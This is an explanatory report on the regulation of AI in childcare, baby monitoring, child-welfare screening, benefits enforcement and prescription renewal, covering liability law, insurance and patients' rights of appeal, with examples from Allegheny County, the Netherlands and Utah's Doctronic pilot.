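In Europe, the AI Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities can apply to toys. The European Parliament gives the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour. A toy that is merely a poor influence would probably fall outside the ban. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, which reached its third version in December 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy and attention to the child's best interests and development. The guidance is voluntary, so families can't enforce it.

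### AI advice to parents

Adam's Law bars a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose a child who is using it, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. That rule doesn't help the father with the feverish daughter, because he is the user and an adult.

The best-known figure for AI accuracy in diagnosing children's illnesses is alarming but out of date. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies*, Barile and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 published cases. It diagnosed 17 correctly, and another 11 answers were related to the right diagnosis but too broad. Journals choose such cases because they are difficult, and models have since improved greatly. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that a system using OpenAI's o3 model solved up to 85.5% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most of them about adults. The father,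 though, needs to know whether his daughter should go to hospital tonight. Bean and colleagues found that ordinary users got little help with this kind of decision, even from models that could name the illness.

Parents can't easily judge a chatbot's advice from how it reads. In *The Critical Need for Expert Oversight of ChatGPT* (2024), Leslie-Miller and colleagues showed 116 parents short texts on topics such as infant feeding and sleep, without saying whether experts or ChatGPT had written them. The parents rated the two similarly, and where the ratings differed, they tended to find ChatGPT more trustworthy and accurate. Experts had guided the prompts, so the parents may have been right about these texts. But if good and bad advice sound equally competent, a parent's confidence in the advice is weak evidence that it is good.

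### Baby monitors

Owlet, an American company, makes a sock that measures a baby's pulse and blood oxygen and alerts parents if either is outside a set range. In 2021 the FDA warned Owlet that an earlier version was a medical device being sold without authorisation, and Owlet withdrew it. The FDA authorised a new version, the Dream Sock, in 2023 for healthy babies aged 1 to 18 months, and cleared a prescription version, BabySat, for babies under a doctor's care. Camera monitors such as Nanit's, which tracks breathing movements, are consumer products, so buyers can't assume the FDA has checked how many emergencies they miss.

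Some home baby monitors have been very inaccurate. Bonafide and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors*, tested two of them on 30 babies alongside hospital equipment. An older Owlet sock detected low oxygen inconsistently, and the Baby Vida never detected it.

Even an accurate sensor may not save lives. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to rely on home monitors to prevent sudden infant death, because there is no good evidence that they work. Emergencies are also so rare that most alarms will be false. If a monitor gives one false alarm every 200 nights and one baby in 1,000 has an emergency in a year, 1,000 families will get about 1,800 false alarms and one real one in that year. Checking on a sleeping baby takes little effort, but some parents will take a healthy child to hospital. Others may trust the monitor enough to let their baby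 sleep on its front, which raises the risk of sudden infant death.

### Scoring reports of neglect in Allegheny County

When someone reports to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that a child is neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when making this decision. The tool uses county records on the family, such as earlier reports, jail stays and use of public services, to predict how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. It converts this prediction into a score from 1 to 20. For some of the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the tool.

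The tool predicts what officials will do, as a proxy for how much danger the child is in. If officials have been quicker to remove Black or poor children, the tool can learn the same pattern, just as the hospital software that predicted costs learned from unequal treatment. Poor families also leave more records because they use more public services. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks called this poverty profiling. The tool's developers answered part of the criticism by checking the scores against hospital records, which don't depend on the county's decisions. Children with the highest scores went to hospital with injuries about three times as often as those in the lower half, according to a 2020 paper by Vaithianathan and colleagues. This is good evidence that the scores partly reflect real danger, although an injury isn't always a sign of neglect.

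Two evaluations of racial disparity reached different but compatible results because they made different comparisons. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, whom the county commissioned, compared screeners with and without the tool. They found in 2019 that screeners with the tool were somewhat better at identifying children who needed help, and that the gap between Black and White children in opened cases had narrowed. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared screeners using the tool with the tool by itself. They calculated that following the scores alone would have produced a 20-point racial gap in investigation rates, and that workers' own decisions cut it to 9 points. The county called this scenario hypothetical because the tool has never decided alone. Together, the findings are an argument against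 delegating these decisions to the tool.

Human review also worked better in Allegheny than experiments on automation bias would suggest. For a time, a fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. The screeners could hear the caller's account and see many of the records the tool used. A nurse who approves each renewal in a minute may not have time to check comparable information.

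In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities. The county replied that such parents may need extra support. This is a weak defence, because a high score leads to an investigation rather than an offer of help. Families don't learn their scores, so they can't point out mistakes in the records used to calculate them.

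### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harm came mainly from what officials did after software flagged a family. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and officials who received flagged cases got no information about why the scores were high.

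Officials suspected many parents of fraud over small errors, such as a missing signature, and demanded that they repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice". The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. More than 1,600 children of affected parents were taken into care, according to Statistics Netherlands, which found no evidence that the scandal had made this more likely.

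A more accurate model would have reduced the discrimination but left the penalties unchanged. The same flag could have led to a letter asking for the missing signature, and a wrong flag would then have taken a family ten minutes to resolve. Assessing such a system therefore requires looking at both its error rate and the rules that apply after it flags somebody. The EU's AI Act lists software that helps authorities decide on public benefits as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the requirements for such software. The Dutch parents had to challenge decisions without those requirements, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

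## Liability, insurance and the right of appeal

The Dutch government offered each wronged family at least €30,000, years after the damage. A company that sells care software can promise in advance to compensate anyone its software harms, which also gives the company a reason to prevent the harm.

The promise to compensate injured patients can also show how confident the company is. Suppose an injury costs $300,000 on average and a renewal sells for $4, the price in Utah. A company whose software injures one patient in 200,000 should expect to pay $1.50 per renewal, which it can afford. If the software injures one patient in 20,000, the expected cost is $15, and the company would lose money on every sale. But a start-up with $1 million can't lose more than that, however many people it injures, so its promise means little without insurance.

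### Four possible defendants

Suppose the man with high blood pressure renews his lisinopril through such a service. A hospital test last month showed that his kidneys were failing, but the software has no access to the result and he doesn't mention it. Six weeks later he is in intensive care with dangerously high potassium.

In the United States, an injured person would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that a defendant owed them reasonable care and failed to provide it, and that this failure caused their injury. The evidence would differ for each defendant.

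| Defendant | What he would try to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It designed, tested or updated the software carelessly | The software worked as intended, and he left out the test |
| Company running the service | It should have asked for recent kidney results | Ordinary clinics often renew without them |
| Supervising clinician | A reasonably careful clinician would have refused | The clinician never saw the case |
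| Health system | It chose or monitored the software carelessly, or employed a careless clinician | It followed accepted practice |

One company may fill two of these roles, as Doctronic does in Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot there by arguing that the pilot met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every refill. A patient injured in a later phase, without that review, could cite this argument against the company. In response, the company could cite the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), in which the state argues that everyday renewals often rest on no more information than renewals in the pilot.

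The man could also sue the developer under product liability law, which concerns the product rather than its maker's conduct. In many states he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one that never renews lisinopril without a recent kidney test, would have been safer. American courts haven't resolved whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user, but the parties later settled.

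Federal approval can block some of these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. Few AI products have gone through that review, so the ruling protects few of their makers.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients like him would become this ill within a year anyway, and that a wrong renewal raises the number to 16. Wrong renewals would then cause six of the 16 illnesses, or about 38%. Courts usually ask whether the mistake more likely than not caused the injury, so all 16 patients could lose unless they had evidence about their own cases, such as a rise in potassium soon after the renewal.

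### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European consumers have had a right to compensation for defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The 2024 revision expressly covers software, including AI, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. An injured person would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but this liability does not cover lost money. A family that pays for private help after software wrongly cuts an older person's care hours would need to rely on other laws to recover that money.

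The Directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. Makers remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce, and they can't use their terms of service to limit what they owe. But the new rules cover only products that go on the market or into use after 9 December.

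Claims against a doctor or hospital still depend mostly on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, then withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing liability rules back.

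### Doctronic's promise

Doctronic has a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI. According to AINews, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said "we will take the risk" when patients have problems, whether or not the AI caused them. In the company's view, the policy ensures that the AI meets the same legal standards as a doctor, Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*. The policy can't ensure this alone, because liability insurance generally pays only when the company is legally responsible, and courts decide when it is. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello said the courts haven't worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

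Mello's article *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that Doctronic's public terms disclaimed liability for the system. Doctronic had changed this by June, and its current *Terms of Service* cap its liability for Utah renewals at the limits of its insurance. The terms don't state those limits, and the state's agreement with the company sets no minimum for them, so a patient can't tell whether the cap is $100,000 or $10 million.

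Patients also agree to private arbitration instead of court, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days, and they give up the right to join a class action. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts, so these cases would do little to answer the question Mello raised.

Each renewal has a named doctor, and the terms treat the renewal as that doctor's practice of medicine even if the doctor never reviews it. Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state won't discipline a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber. But injured patients keep all their legal remedies, so the doctor could still face a lawsuit.

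Doctronic accepts much less financial responsibility for its free chatbot than for renewals. It accepts no liability for the chatbot's answers, and caps damages at $200 or the amount the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater. If the father with the feverish daughter used the chatbot, Doctronic would also tell him in its terms to consult a paediatrician. A court might refuse to enforce the cap, especially against a child who never agreed to it.

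### Pricing a policy for an AI system

An insurer estimates what it will pay in claims and adds a loading, which covers its costs and the risk that the estimate is too low. With the same invented figures as before, a policy for 100,000 renewals a year might work out like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries | 100,000 × 1/200,000 | 0.5 a year |
| Expected payouts | 0.5 × $300,000 | $150,000 |
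| Loading | 100% of expected payouts | $150,000 |
| Premium | $150,000 + $150,000 | $300,000, or $3 per renewal |

Nobody knows the injury rate. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has publicly claimed no adverse events, but its AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by September, and even 600 without harm would rule out only injury rates above about 1 in 200. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would cost $150 million in payouts, a thousand times the estimate in the table. Doctors also checked most or all of the renewals its AI had completed before they went through, so the record is weak evidence about the software alone. An insurer can start from claims against human doctors, but software may make different mistakes.

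A single system's errors tend to occur together, so the claims could also arrive all at once. If the software injured nobody for 199 years and then 100 people in one year, the average would still be 0.5 injuries a year, but the insurer would owe $30 million at once, equal to 100 years of premiums.

Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe a report that expects insurers to strengthen their aggregation clauses. These clauses typically treat claims with a common cause as one claim with one limit. If the limit were $1 million, 100 patients with $300,000 injuries would get $10,000 each from the insurance. A company whose terms cap its liability at its insurance limits might owe them nothing more.

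Many insurers may be covering AI by accident, because their older policies don't mention it. Hogan Lovells' *Insuring AI risks* calls this silent cover and warns that insurers may start to exclude AI. Lawyers are already discussing how to word such exclusions. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), an April presentation to the Lloyd's insurance market, included an "absolute exclusion" for AI risks. Some malpractice insurers are instead offering special AI cover, according to Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025). A doctor who works with these systems can't assume that an ordinary malpractice policy will cover claims involving AI.

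Insurers can also improve safety by charging careful companies less. The report that Francis-Pike and colleagues describe suggests that premiums may come to reflect how well a firm governs its AI. An insurer could offer a company a discount for returning its system to full human review after every major update, a safeguard that Utah's agreement with Doctronic lacks.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

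A patient who can challenge a decision in time may avoid the harm, whereas compensation comes only afterward. To challenge it, she needs to know that AI was involved and the reasons for the decision. She also needs someone who can reverse it, and an independent appeal if that person refuses. An appeal is much weaker without the reasons. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to uncover errors in the software that cut people's care hours.

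Utah's agreement is strong on notice. Before a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state, and patients must acknowledge this. They also have the right to ask for a doctor, who can reverse the decision. The agreement is weaker on giving patients reasons for decisions. Doctronic must log each step of a decision for review, but the state exempted its AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to make medical records available to patients. A patient who wants to know why the software renewed a prescription may therefore need a lawyer to get the log.

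Appeals also work much better against refusals than against approvals. If the software refuses to renew a prescription, the patient will notice and can complain. The man with failing kidneys got the tablets he asked for, so he had no reason to appeal.

Most of the legal protection against AI in health insurance concerns denials of care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and bars insurers' software from relying only on group data. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review treatment requests from using automated systems, even partly, to make denials. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. Federal rules also require a clinician to review these denials in Medicare Advantage.

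These laws have gaps. State insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers that pay for their staff's care directly, and those employers cover most Americans who have insurance through work. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that a presidential order of December 2025 also tells federal agencies to look for state AI laws to challenge. Even when a clinician must make the decision, they may simply follow the software. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review*, list this automation bias among their concerns and conclude that insurers' own controls have not fully ensured responsible use.

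In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. People subject to such decisions can generally ask a human to intervene and contest the result. By the same reasoning, a care-needs score that officials almost always follow might count as an automated decision even if an official signs each decision letter.

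For someone who depends on daily help, keeping that help during an appeal may matter even more than getting an explanation of the decision. An explanation is worth much less if it arrives after three months without help getting out of bed. Under Medicaid, a person who appeals before a cut takes effect can usually keep her existing care until the hearing.

### Objections to relying on liability

Damages cannot reverse a death, but the threat of having to pay them may prevent some deaths. This threat is weakest in the care of children and older people because damages for a death often depend on lost earnings. The death of a retired woman may cost a company less than an injury to a 40-year-old engineer. Regulators therefore need to set minimum safety standards for eldercare and childcare products instead of leaving safety to the courts.

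The people most at risk also rarely sue. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) found that 97% of patients injured by negligence did not sue, and that those who didn't were more likely to be poor or at least 75 years old. If a company pays for only 3% of the injuries it causes, it has little financial reason to prevent the rest. A relative can sue on behalf of someone with dementia, but that relative may have installed the software.

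One remedy is to pay injured patients without waiting for a lawsuit. Utah's Medical Candor Act lets providers discuss an injury confidentially with the patient and offer compensation without admitting liability. The patient can still go to court, according to a guide from the malpractice insurer COPIC (2024). But somebody has to notice the injury first, and confidential talks don't warn other patients. New Zealand goes further with a public scheme that compensates people for treatment injuries without proof of fault. Patients there largely give up the right to sue for compensation, which removes some of the pressure on careless providers.

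Liability can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Oskowitz expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If one doctor were the named prescriber for 200,000 renewals a year, checking each for a minute would take over 3,300 hours, far more than a working year. Suing that doctor over one wrong renewal would not improve the software.

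Freeing clinicians from all liability would also be a mistake, because those who review cases need a reason to look carefully. It would be fairer to hold clinicians liable for the cases they reviewed with enough time and information, and the company liable for the rest. Courts may take years to reach that position, but clinicians and companies can agree to it by contract now. Before agreeing to be a named prescriber, a doctor should get those terms in writing and read the insurance policy that backs them.
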